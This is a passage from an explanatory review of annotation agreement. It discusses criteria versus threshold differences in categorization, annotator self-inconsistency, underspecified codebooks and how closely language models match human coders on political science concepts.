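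Each group has its own 24 item positions, which capture its criteria. Each student has a single threshold. For sports, the model put hiking at −1.25 and darts at 0.38 in one group, and hiking at 0.45 and darts at −0.95 in the other. With $\alpha_g$ set to 1 for illustration, the equation gives these probabilities of a yes:

| Student | Hiking | Darts |
|---|---|---|
| Darts-first group, threshold 0 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
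| Darts-first group, threshold −1 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Hiking-first group, threshold 0 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Hiking-first group, threshold −1 | 0.81 | 0.51 |

Lowering the threshold raises both probabilities in a row but never changes which is higher. Only moving to the other group does that.

### What the model found for the eight categories

Verheyen and Storms fitted the model with one to five groups for each category. They chose between the versions using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that falls as fit improves and rises with every added parameter, so lower is better. For sports, the score was 3,531 with one group, 3,290 with two and 3,413 with three.

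| Category | Groups | Share of students | Correlation between the groups' item positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits, vegetables, furniture | 1 | 100% | – |
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% | 0.91 |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% | 0.89 |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% | 0.79 |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% | 0.73 |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.73 to 0.77 |

Different thresholds alone could explain the disagreement in three categories, but explaining it in five others also required different criteria. This is striking because the participants were all students of the same subject at the same university, and they answered together in one auditorium. The correlations show that the groups still had a lot in common, but they differed on particular items. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, the larger group for the fish category placed whales at 0.11 and oysters at −2.45, while the smaller group placed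 whales at −0.80 and oysters at 1.14.

The aim of a second study was to identify the criteria. Students listed features that matter for each category, and five others judged which features each item had. Verheyen and Storms condensed these judgements into a few dimensions and tested which ones predicted each group's item positions. Physical activity mattered to both sports groups. Having rules, taking place indoors and doing the activity alone mattered only to the group that favoured darts. A "criterion" here is therefore a set of weighted features, and two groups can share most of them.

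Verheyen and Storms acknowledge that the method may divide people into separate groups when their weights actually vary continuously. A one-group result also doesn't prove that everybody used the same criteria, because each extra group adds 24 parameters, and a handful of unusual students isn't enough to justify adding them.

The model also can't separate differences in criteria from differences in beliefs about the items. Verheyen, Droeshout and Storms (2019), in *Age-Related Degree and Criteria Differences in Semantic Categorization*, discuss two people who agree on how much effort a profession must take but disagree about how much effort video game testing takes. The item's position differs between them, so the paper counts this as a criteria difference. For someone repairing a codebook, it is closer to a gap in background knowledge, and rewriting the definition of "profession" wouldn't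 help. Among the 1,868 adults in the paper's analysis, people aged 62 and over had reliably lower thresholds for fish and vegetables than the younger group, and on average about three of the 24 items in a category had different positions for the two groups.

### People who disagree with themselves

Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, tested whether people give the same answer when asked the same question twice, as they mostly should if one person can hold only one set of criteria. Sixty students judged 132 pairs of an item and a category, then judged the same pairs again about a month later. Three categories were ordinary ones (fish, sports and tools), and three were made up for a purpose, such as things to rescue from a burning house. The students changed their answers on 16% of the questions about ordinary categories and 19% of the others.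 Only eight of the 132 items got consistent answers from everyone, among them goldfish, tennis, hammer and, for the burning house, people.

Psychologists had usually explained such reversals as shifting thresholds. To test this, Verheyen and colleagues added both sets of answers to earlier data and ran the mixture model, treating each student's two sessions as if they came from different people. Between sessions, 73% of the students changed criteria group in at least one category. For sports, 14 of the 59 students who had changed any answer also changed group. Most students who switched had a high probability of belonging to a group in the first session and a low probability of belonging to it in the second, so they were not just students the model could barely place.

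The 73% figure is probably too high for words in general, as Verheyen and colleagues acknowledge. They chose categories that had already shown differences in criteria, and they counted a change between "unknown" and a definite answer as a reversal. Two earlier studies with a wider range of categories found that 12% and 10% of answers changed.

Self-inconsistency limits how well two people can agree. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that two annotators say yes to a particular text. If every label is an independent draw, the first annotator repeats a label with probability $s_1 = p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and the second with probability $s_2 = q^2 + (1-q)^2$. The probability that they agree with each other is

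$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = \frac{s_1+s_2}{2} - (p-q)^2$$

Agreement between two people therefore can't exceed the average of their agreement with themselves, and it falls below that average whenever $p$ and $q$ differ. Two annotators who each repeat 84% of their labels can expect to agree on at most 84% of texts. If they each say yes half the time, 84% agreement is a kappa of 0.68, which is below Krippendorff's 0.80 threshold even if they understand the concept identically. This limit applies to single labels, and taking the majority of several labels from each person would raise it. If annotators remember their first answers, they will look more consistent than they are, and the calculated limit will be too high.

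There is some evidence on passages too. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), a person relabelled news texts by topic without seeing the earlier labels, and the two rounds had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments, gave each segment one of seven labels, and repeated the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places both times but labelled the segments differently. Much the same sequence of labels appeared again, starting one step earlier or later, so carelessness is a poor explanation for the changes.

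Few projects measure whether annotators agree with themselves. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a search of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, only 56 of which reported this.

### How many meanings a common word has

Verheyen and Storms found at most three groups per category. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, used a finer measure and found far more. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target word, either an animal such as "finch" or the name of a US politician. Participants answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question appeared twice in the session, and each time participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

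A clustering program then grouped the people who had the same target word by their answers. It is set up to use few clusters but adds one when the existing clusters can't explain the differences between answers. Marti and colleagues set its allowance for noise so that two answers from the same cluster would match 88% of the time, as often as participants repeated their own answers. Ordinary inconsistency should therefore not create extra clusters. With about 100 people per word, the program found 5 to 13 clusters for animals and 9 to 19 for politicians.

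A sample will miss rare variants, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have failed to catch. In its basic form, with $n$ people, $S_{obs}$ observed clusters, $f_1$ clusters of one person and $f_2$ clusters of two,

$$\hat{S} = S_{obs} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

If 90 people fell into ten clusters, four with one member and two with two, the estimate for the whole population would be about 14 clusters. The paper used a refined version of this calculation and got estimates from about 5 to 50, depending on the word. It summarises these as at least ten to thirty variants for even common nouns, but since some estimates are near five, ten to thirty is better read as a typical range than as a minimum for every word.

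The paper also reports average agreement of 50% between people, with a range from 33% to 62%. The 33% is puzzling because, on questions with two possible answers, the average agreement over all pairs in a large group can't fall much below 50%. It must come from some other calculation. The clusters are clearer. The chance that two random people share a variant was roughly 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

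Participants were mostly unaware of this variation. They guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them, even on questions where almost nobody did, and their guesses rose only when actual agreement was above about 80%. Someone who writes a one-word concept name is likely to make the same mistake and see no need for a definition.

Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still pick out exactly the same finches, so the first experiment doesn't show that people have ten or more different ideas of which birds are finches. In the second experiment, which is closer to annotation, a thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about features, such as "Is a finch smart?", and clustering their answers gave similar numbers. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery, but people split over whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues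 concede that the split may come from different meanings of "graceful" rather than of "seal". That would be just as much of a problem for an annotator who has to apply an adjective to a text.

### From words to passages

The psychological studies all used single words or short phrases, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to passages. The categorization studies deliberately used many borderline items, whereas most texts in a real collection clearly fall outside any one concept. Annotators usually have a codebook, which may narrow the criteria. But a passage can be sarcastic, contain several relevant features or depend on facts outside it, none of which arises when someone judges a single word such as "hiking".

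The distinction between criteria and thresholds applies here too. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), three professional copy-editors decided whether news articles and short answers to search queries were "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI-generated text. The editors worked from the same guide, yet they agreed about as often as expected by chance, with pairwise kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. They also highlighted faults in each text. Low information density, irrelevance, factual errors and bias all predicted one editor's verdicts, while only low density predicted another's. None of the faults reliably predicted the third editor's verdicts, which could reflect unusual criteria, inconsistency or too little data. The guide defines slop as "some combination of" several faults and lets editors decide how much each one counts, so differences in criteria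 are unsurprising.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a model of hate speech ratings that accounts for differences in threshold. Each rater has a "severity", and raters with high severity have a higher threshold for hatefulness, so they are less likely to label a comment as hate speech. Such a model can correct for strict and lenient raters, but it resembles the one-group version of the mixture model in placing all comments on a single scale. It therefore cannot represent raters who would order the comments differently.

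Fitting the full mixture model is rarely practical for annotation. Verheyen and Storms had 250 people per category, while most text projects have two to five annotators. With so few annotators, the texts they disagree about are often the best available evidence of why they disagree.

### What the overlap between two annotators reveals

Suppose two annotators label 100 texts for "Advocacy". In one case, the first marks 10 texts, and the second marks the same 10 plus 20 more. In the other, each marks 20 texts, with 10 in common.

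| | Threshold case | Criteria case |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the first says yes | 0 | 10 |
| Only the second says yes | 20 | 10 |
| Both say no | 70 | 70 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Kappa, which corrects for each annotator's rate of saying yes, differs only slightly between the two cases. Alpha is the same in both because it pools the annotators' labels, and each case has 40 yes labels and 20 texts on which the annotators disagree.

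The direction of the disagreements is much more informative. In the threshold case, the same annotator marked all 20 disputed texts, as expected under a Guttman structure, where two people rank the texts identically but stop at different points. In the criteria case, each annotator marked 10 texts that the other did not. Since each marked 20 texts in total, they would have marked the same 20 if they shared a ranking and applied it consistently. They must therefore either rank the texts differently or apply their ranking inconsistently.

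Neither pattern proves why two annotators disagree. Careless annotators also produce disagreements in both directions. If both annotators relabel the texts after a few weeks and mostly repeat their original labels, carelessness can't be the main cause. One-way disagreement can also come from a broader criterion. If the first annotator counts requests for action and the second counts those plus thanks to campaigners, the second will again select every text the first does. Someone has to read the 20 extra texts to see whether they contain weak requests or thanks.

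In the third round of labelling for *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of texts, while two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer's agreement with each of them was very low (AC1 of 0.08 and 0.11). If all three labelled the same texts, these figures imply that in each pairing the newcomer alone found stigma in 40% to 45% of the texts, and the returning annotator alone found it in 5% or fewer. The newcomer therefore probably had either a lower threshold for stigma or a broader idea of what counts as stigma.

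## When low agreement shows that a concept name is underspecified

A concept name is underspecified when its wording and codebook leave open decisions that annotators must make to label the texts. Low agreement can have other causes, though researchers often treat it as a sign of underspecification. The coefficient may be low because the concept is rare or the sample is small, and some real disagreement comes from careless annotators or unclear texts. The most direct test for underspecification is to write down the missing decision, keep everything else the same and see whether agreement rises.

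### Three kinds of definition

Halterman and Keith (2026), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish three kinds of definition by how much they specify. A bare label, as in "Is this a protest?", relies on the annotator to know what the word means. A dictionary entry gives a general meaning, such as "a public (often organized) manifestation of dissent". A stipulative definition fixes what the word means in a particular project. By this standard, LLooM's one question about "Advocacy" is hardly more than a bare label, while the six-part record for "Build Quality" is a stipulative definition.

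Projects need to stipulate definitions because they use the same word for different things. Halterman and Keith compared four codebooks for "protest". ACE is a programme for extracting events from text, ACLED is a hand-coded dataset on political violence and protest, CAMEO is a coding scheme for machine-coded event data, and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) records protests in the United States.

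| Does it count as a protest? | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by the protesters | Yes, riots count | No | Yes, as a subclass | Yes |
| One person alone | No, needs "a large number" | No, needs three or more | Implicitly yes | Yes, no size limit |
| Labour strike | Yes | No, unless people also demonstrate | Yes, as a subclass | Not coded, for lack of resources |
| Online protest | Probably not | No | Not mentioned | Yes |
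| Hunger strike | Not mentioned | No | Yes, as a subclass | Not mentioned |

The correct label for Halterman and Keith's test sentence, "a group of angry youth smashed the windows of businesses", depends on the codebook. ACLED doesn't count it as a protest because the participants are violent, while a codebook that includes riots can count it. None of the four definitions of protest is more accurate, since each serves a different purpose. Two annotators given only the word "protest" could therefore give opposite labels and each be right under a respectable definition.

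Even a stipulative definition can leave it unclear whether the concept name covers this sentence. The ACE definition, which Halterman and Keith print in full, requires a large number of people who come together in public "to protest or demand some sort of official action". The sentence mentions "a group" but doesn't give its size or any demand, so an annotator still has to guess.

Halterman and Keith call a wrong label a conceptualization error if it results from an incomplete codebook, and a scoring error if the codebook was complete but the annotator misapplied it. They suggest testing a codebook by giving it to two experts who work separately and have no other instructions. Suppose that every text $X_i$ has one correct label $Y_i$ under a complete codebook $C$, and that experts never misapply a codebook. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two experts' labels, then

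$$f_1(X_i, C) = f_2(X_i, C) = Y_i$$

for every text, so any disagreement means that the codebook is incomplete.

The logic is sound, but it assumes that texts are unambiguous, concepts are objective and annotators make no mistakes. Halterman and Keith acknowledge that this limits the test in practice. In a real project, an incomplete codebook is only one of several possible causes of low agreement.

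Their other standard, which doesn't depend on agreement, is that a codebook is complete enough if it covers every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant. Several gaps in the table are visible this way before anyone labels a text. Human annotators also expose gaps by asking questions such as "Do labor strikes count?"

### The same task with clearer categories

Badly designed tasks can also lower agreement. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025), in *PROXANN*, checked for this while evaluating topic models, which are programs that group related documents without naming the groups. Each annotator read seven documents and 15 keywords from one group and named the category they seemed to share. The annotator then rated seven more documents from 1 to 5 for how well they fitted that category, and ranked them by how representative they were.

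The main study used eight topics from each of three topic models for Wikipedia articles, and another eight from each for summaries of US bills. After attention checks, each topic still had answers from at least three people. A pilot study used six groups that Hoyle and colleagues built from Wikipedia's own category labels, so that all the documents annotators read before naming a group belonged together.

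| Source of the groups | Krippendorff's alpha, fit | Krippendorff's alpha, ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Known Wikipedia categories (pilot) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Topic models, Wikipedia (pilot) | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| Topic models, Wikipedia (main study) | 0.55 to 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| Topic models, US bills (main study) | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.34 to 0.49 |

Alphas were high for the known categories, which shows that people can do the task consistently when the category is clear. If the instructions had been confusing or the rating scale unusable, agreement would have been low for those categories too. Hoyle and colleagues conclude that low agreement elsewhere probably reflects a poor topic. The low-agreement topics they read tended to be too broad or to mix several themes.

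One topic from the bills had the keywords "act", "consumer", "credit", "employee" and "card". The names written for it include "Individual Protection Laws" and "Proposed employee protections". A bill on credit card fees plausibly fits the first name but not the second. Two people can disagree about the bill without either making a mistake, because they are applying different concepts.

The gap between 0.80 and 0.31 is weaker evidence about the bills than it appears. The known categories came from Wikipedia, which is written for a general audience, so the pilot doesn't show that the annotators knew enough about legislation to judge bills. The fairest comparison is within the pilot, where the material was the same and clearer categories raised alpha for fit by about 0.2. Some of that gain may come from easier documents, because Hoyle and colleagues ranked all true members of a category above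 all non-members.

Not all the topics from the bills were bad. Alpha varied widely between them, with standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.30. Each topic's coefficient also rests on only seven documents, and Hoyle and colleagues warn that skewed ratings can lower alpha. Still, annotators often disagreed on the bills even though the researchers had told them to give the answers most people would agree with and paid a bonus for matching the others' rankings.

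### Fourteen concepts from political science

ProxAnn's annotators invented their own concept names. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested names that came with a codebook. They took one concept from each of 14 published political science studies, along with 100 random texts from each study's collection. The three researchers, all PhD students trained in political science, separately labelled every text yes or no, without a practice round or any discussion of difficult cases. Language models and online workers used the same codebooks.

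Most of the original studies had not published their instructions, so GPT-5.5 drafted a short codebook from each article, and the researchers checked and corrected it. The drafting prompt asked for at most ten words each on the definition, when to answer yes, when to answer no and which cases are tricky.

| Concept | Texts | Alpha | Texts that split the coders | Share of the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
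| Negative campaigning | Messages in a laboratory election | 0.87 | 2 | 5% |
| Taxes | Survey answers on climate policy | 0.75 | 10 | 15% |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.73 | 18 | 34% |
| Finance | Summaries of EU legislation | 0.64 | 21 | 26% |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.46 | 23 | 17% |
| Climate security | UN speeches | 0.43 | 19 | 13% |
| Gun control | Editorials and letters | 0.41 | 42 | 39% |
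| Western dysfunction | State-media video descriptions | 0.39 | 17 | 10% |
| Fund allocation | Indian village assemblies | 0.38 | 22 | 14% |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with US diplomats | 0.37 | 15 | 9% |
| Art of rulership | Medieval advice to rulers | 0.36 | 37 | 26% |
| Adversary domestic politics | Cold War advice to US leaders | 0.27 | 54 | 43% |
| Smoking ban enforcement | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.22 | 45 | 26% |
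| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.02 | 70 | 35% |

Nakamura and colleagues report alpha and raw agreement, and the last two columns are calculated from those. With three coders, every split is two against one, so two of the three pairs disagree. The number of split texts out of 100 is therefore 150 times the share of disagreeing pairs.

For "emotive rhetoric", the coders did no better than chance. Three people labelling the speeches at random, with the same overall rate of yes labels, would be expected to split on about 68 of the 100. The codebook defines emotive rhetoric as language that elicits an emotional response "beyond literal policy content". It lists "strong language without clear emotional appeal or intent" as a tricky case but doesn't specify which label to give it. In one of the disputed speeches, a minister thanks a colleague "who has run such an effective campaign".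 Thanks and praise are routine in the British parliament, and the codebook doesn't make clear whether they count as emotive.

This name seems clearly underspecified. But the codebook for "fiscal policy" has a similar gap, and its alpha is 0.73. It lists economic discussion without explicit fiscal instruments as a tricky case and, again, gives no label for it. Presumably few of the loan conditions were cases of this kind, or the coders happened to label them the same way. An unresolved case lowers agreement only if it comes up often in the texts and annotators label it differently. Alpha therefore depends on the collection of texts as well as on the concept name.

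### Testing a revised codebook

Nakamura and colleagues tested this directly with "adversary domestic politics", a concept from a study of what advisers told US leaders during Cold War crises. Annotators have to decide whether a text is mainly about the opponent's politics and willingness to fight or about military matters. One of the researchers wrote a more detailed codebook, and all three then labelled the same 100 texts again. Alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64.

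The same coders agreed much more about the same texts when they used a new codebook. This is good evidence that the original instructions caused a large part of the disagreement, since a new codebook should have made little difference if most of the disagreement had come from careless coders or hopelessly ambiguous texts.

The coders had seen the texts before, and one of them had written the new instructions, so practice and familiarity may explain some of the gain. It is also unclear what the revision changed. Nakamura and colleagues describe clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases, but the definition and rules are nearly identical in the two versions they print. The visible addition is four example passages, two political and two military. If the coders used the codebooks as printed, most of the revision's effect came from the examples.

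An experiment by Nakamura and colleagues helps with the first complication. They randomly assigned ten online workers to the original codebook and twelve to the revised one, and both groups labelled the same 20 new texts. Alpha was 0.05 within the group using the original codebook and 0.36 within the other. A preregistered test found significantly less disagreement per text with the revised codebook (p = 0.005). The workers' raw agreement with the three researchers was only slightly higher with the revised codebook (66% versus 60%), and that difference could be due to chance. The revision therefore made the workers more consistent with one another, but it is less certain that it brought them closer to the researchers' reading of the concept.

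Most of the recent language models also agreed more with the researchers after the revision, and several reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models from 2024, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the revised codebook. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that weaker models find longer instructions harder to follow. A team that tested its revision only on one of those two models would have wrongly concluded that the new codebook was less clear.

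Agreement could also rise because the instructions lead everyone to apply the same wrong concept. To check for this, Nakamura and colleagues compared their labels with those from the original study. Under the revised codebook, they disagreed with the original labels about as often as with one another, so there is no sign that the revision led them away from the intended concept.

This test covered only one concept, which had plenty of room for improvement. The revised alpha of 0.64 is still below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667. One likely reason is that both versions warn that texts mixing military and political assessments "may be hard to code" without specifying how to code them. One disputed memo mixes the two by discussing diplomatic steps to stop foreign military aid from reaching Angolan rebels.

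### Other reasons for a low coefficient

**The concept is rare.** Kappa and alpha tend to be lower for rare concepts, so a team should check how often each label occurs. For yes-or-no labels, published figures are often enough to work this out. If $P_o$ is raw agreement and $p$ is the share of yes labels,

$$2p(1-p) \approx \frac{1-P_o}{1-\alpha}$$

The equation gives the share of the rarer label but not whether that label is yes or no. For "emotive rhetoric" the share is 35%, so rarity can't explain why its alpha is near zero. Lopsided labels don't always produce a low alpha either, since "negative campaigning" has the most lopsided labels of the 14 concepts and the highest alpha.

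"Commercial issues" is harder to judge. The coders split on only 15 texts, but when one said yes, another agreed only about 42% of the time. That is real disagreement about what the name covers, although the 42% figure comes from only about 26 yes labels among 300. Labeling more texts before rewriting the codebook would be sensible.

Low agreement may also reflect coders' lack of training or expertise. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. To test whether expertise mattered, they recruited five political scientists who specialize in the subjects of the climate security and fiscal policy studies. The experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that most language models labelled the same way, and 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. The three PhD students agreed at the same two rates, so expertise made no visible difference.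 However, the samples were small, and neither concept was among those with the lowest agreement.

Another check used two earlier studies whose coders had worked from detailed instructions. In one, coders decided whether manifesto sentences concerned economic policy, social policy or neither. In the other, they decided whether manifesto sentences were nostalgic. With the original codebooks, the three researchers reached average alphas of 0.51 and 0.55, compared with 0.45 and 0.56 for the original coders. The researchers' lack of training is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for low agreement in these tasks.

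These results also show that a long codebook can still be unclear. The nostalgia codebook borrows a definition from psychology about fond memories of important events, "usually experienced with close others", but one of its examples of a nostalgic sentence is about farmers who have protected the environment for thousands of years. An annotator who relies on the definition would probably reject that sentence, while one who relies on the examples would accept similar ones.

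Training can hide this kind of gap in a codebook. If a team discusses hard cases and settles them by word of mouth, its agreement will rise even though the codebook hasn't changed. A good check is to give the codebook to new annotators who took no part in the discussions. If they agree much less than the team did, the team is using some rules that aren't in the codebook.

Annotators can disagree because some of them made mistakes. A team can check for this by asking annotators to relabel some texts and by looking for slips in the disputed ones. One passage that Nakamura and colleagues list as ambiguous for "gun control" describes a campaign to ban the sale and possession of concealable weapons in California. Their codebook requires a yes for any text that discusses firearm policy, so a no is hard to defend. Whoever answered no probably made a slip or took the name to mean support for gun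 control.

**The texts are ambiguous.** An example for "negative campaigning" reads, in part, "If anyone gives you more, they will have to sacrifice themselves, which they won't." The definition of negative campaigning is clear enough, but this message may or may not be an attack on the opponent.

Annotators disagreed about a UN speech on climate security even though its meaning is clear. The speaker, from the Maldives, describes climate change as "seriously threatening the very survival of our people". The codebook lists existential harm as a tricky case but doesn't say how to label it. Nakamura and colleagues later wrote a version that requires a yes if a text presents climate change as an existential threat that needs urgent action. To tell an underspecified name from an ambiguous text, it helps to ask what an annotator would need to know to settle the label. The text is ambiguous if the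 annotator needs to know what its author meant, and the name is underspecified if the annotator needs a rule.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested whether six general features of the writing, including length, rare words, hedging, negation and unclear pronouns, predict disagreement. Only length was significantly associated with disagreement between the human coders. This is weak evidence that difficult prose doesn't cause most of the disagreements, and it fits their suggestion that ambiguity depends on how a passage relates to the particular coding rules.

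Some annotators disagree because they have different, considered views about what a word should mean. For example, two people may both understand the issue perfectly and still disagree about whether riots count as protests. A team can check for this by writing each view down as a separate rule and giving both rules to new annotators. If the new annotators apply each rule consistently, both rules are clear, and the remaining dispute is over which one should get the name. The original codebook was still underspecified because it didn't choose between them. That choice depends on the project's purpose or on values, so the team can't settle it by measuring agreement.

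### Why high agreement is not proof

High agreement shows only that annotators made the same choices about what their instructions left open. Two people who think of protests as peaceful marches will both exclude riots, even if their instructions never mention violence.

Halterman and Keith simulated a case in which agreement would be perfect and the labels would still be wrong. A researcher wants to study peaceful protests, but the codebook doesn't mention violence, so experts who follow it exactly also count violent events. In the simulation, about 14% of documents contain a peaceful protest and another 5% a violent event, so the experts would all report 19%. Halterman and Keith also estimated the effect of peaceful protests on an outcome that violent events strongly reduce. The estimate was biased no matter how accurate the simulated language model was, and a standard statistical correction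 didn't help because it relied on the experts' labels.

A small pilot can also miss the texts that would reveal the gap. If 5% of documents describe violent events, a random sample of 20 contains none of them about 36% of the time. Annotators could then agree on every text without having to decide whether violence matters.

Teams can also raise agreement by coding every unclear text as "no", but Nakamura and colleagues warn that such a rule may reduce validity. For "emotive rhetoric", it might settle many of the 70 disputed speeches without anyone considering whether a minister's thanks are emotive.

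## How closely language models agree with human annotators

Nakamura and colleagues had language models sort manifesto sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.44 with the original coders, who had reached only 0.45 with one another. Both values are far below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667, but another member of the coders' team would probably have done no better than the models.

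Model-human agreement means little without a figure for human-human agreement on the same texts and codebook. The two figures also have to measure the same thing. Researchers often score a model against the majority label of several people, then compare the result with how well each person matches that majority. This favours the people, because their own labels help form the majority. If three people label texts by tossing coins, each matches the majority 75% of the time, while a fourth coin-tosser matches it 50% of the time.

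A model can also agree with each of two people more often than they agree with each other. If two people each give the usual yes-or-no label for 90% of texts, and their slips are independent, they agree with each other on 82% of texts. A model that always gives the usual label agrees with each of them on 90%.

### LLooM, Policy Projector and news topics

Lam and colleagues reported both kinds of agreement in 2024 for LLooM, which then used GPT-3.5 to score texts. To include both rare and common concepts, they ranked the concepts from each collection by how many texts the model had matched to them and drew one from each quarter of the ranking. For each concept they planned to take 50 texts that the model had matched and 50 that it had not, and they made up any shortage of matches with non-matches. Two members of the research team labelled the political posts, 400 each, using the same five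 answers as the model.

| Concept | Two humans | Model and first human | Model and second human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Event | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Political Party Positions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Social Justice Focus | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Lam and colleagues report average Cohen's kappas of 0.63 and 0.645 between the model and each human, and 0.64 between the two humans, although the four human-human values in the table average 0.62. The results differed greatly between concepts. The model agreed with both people about "Advocacy" more than they agreed with each other, but it did clearly worse on "Social Justice Focus", which is defined only by a question about whether the text emphasizes "working towards a just future". With 100 posts per concept, either difference could be partly due to chance.

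Lam and colleagues also read the texts on which the model and the first annotator disagreed, and found most of the model's labels plausible. When only the model labeled a text a match, as with the post thanking Pennsylvania Democrats, the two labels usually reflected different thresholds for how closely a text must fit the concept. The texts that only the annotator labeled a match often required background knowledge or attention to nuance, as the post about Head Start did.

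They add that the model was generally more willing to match borderline texts, but their figures for the political posts suggest otherwise. Precision, the share of the model's matches that the human confirmed, was 0.95. The F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of the human's matches that the model found), was 0.68, so recall must have been about 0.53. The model therefore missed nearly half of the human's matches and made very few that the human did not. With an accuracy of 0.90, these figures imply that the human matched about 20% of the posts and the model about 11%, far from the even split that the sampling aimed for.

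The other three collections had only one human annotator each. The model's accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.92 on each, but it is unknown whether a second person would have agreed with the annotator more or less often than the model did.

Policy Projector is a later tool from a different team with the same first author, Michelle Lam. It uses concept labels to control what a language model may write. A user defines a concept such as "Medical Advice" and writes a rule that blocks or changes the outputs it covers, so a wrong label directly affects what the model outputs. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool matched texts to concepts with 85.8% accuracy and labelled about as consistently as people did.

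In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data*, two people and GPT-4o each labelled 339 articles in Catalan, Croatian, Greek and Slovenian, choosing one of 17 news topics for each article. All three used the same short topic descriptions. The two people reached an alpha of 0.728 with each other, while GPT-4o reached 0.693 with the first and 0.752 with the second.

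Agreement was highest for "sport" and "weather", with alphas above 0.90. For "religion", "society" and "lifestyle and leisure", the two human annotators agreed with each other much more than with GPT-4o. Both the people and GPT-4o had trouble with "economy, business and finance", where the average alpha was 0.43, probably because the name overlaps with others. A smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels often put business stories about technology sales under "science and technology", and a reader could defend either label.

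Two features of the sample affect these figures. The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of articles for each topic GPT-4o had assigned, so "weather", which makes up less than 1% of ordinary news, counts about as much as "sport", which makes up about 15%. The first annotator also removed articles without a clear topic, about 4% of the total. These were probably among the hardest to label, so agreement on unfiltered news would be lower for both people and the model.

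### Thirteen models and fourteen political concepts

Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 language models the same codebooks and texts as their three human coders. They split the 14 concepts into two groups of seven by how well the human coders agreed with each other.

| Average alpha | Human alpha above 0.4 | Human alpha below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with humans, except Mistral-7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

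Mistral-7B, the oldest of the 13, did worse. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the other models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. That is fair for the best models, but a model at 0.47 is well short of 0.61, so agreement described as "comparable" varies widely within the first group.

In the second group, all 12 models agreed with the humans slightly or clearly better than the humans agreed among themselves. Part of this may be an artefact of the grouping. Each human alpha comes from only 100 texts, so some concepts landed above or below 0.4 by chance. Sorting by those same alphas understates human agreement in the second group and overstates it in the first.

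The codebooks might also suit language models better than people, because GPT-5.5 drafted them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on three studies with codebooks that researchers had written. One was the manifesto task with the alphas of 0.44 and 0.45. In another, coders looked for nostalgia in manifesto sentences. GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with the original coders and Gemma 3-27B reached 0.57, while the coders had reached 0.56 with one another.

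The third study sorts reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached agreement of 0.64 and 0.67 with the published labels, while the three researchers averaged 0.46. The models may have applied the long codebook more carefully. But the dataset dates from 2015, so some of its labels may also have been in their training data.

The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. Nakamura and colleagues recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, who used the same codebooks on 20 texts per concept. The workers' average alpha with the three researchers was 0.20, against 0.33 for the models. The models agreed with the researchers more than the workers did on 11 of the 14 concepts, including "smoking ban enforcement" (0.50 against 0.12). The workers agreed with the researchers more than the models did on "Western dysfunction"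 (0.43 against 0.22). On "gun control", both the models and the workers agreed with the researchers less than expected by chance.

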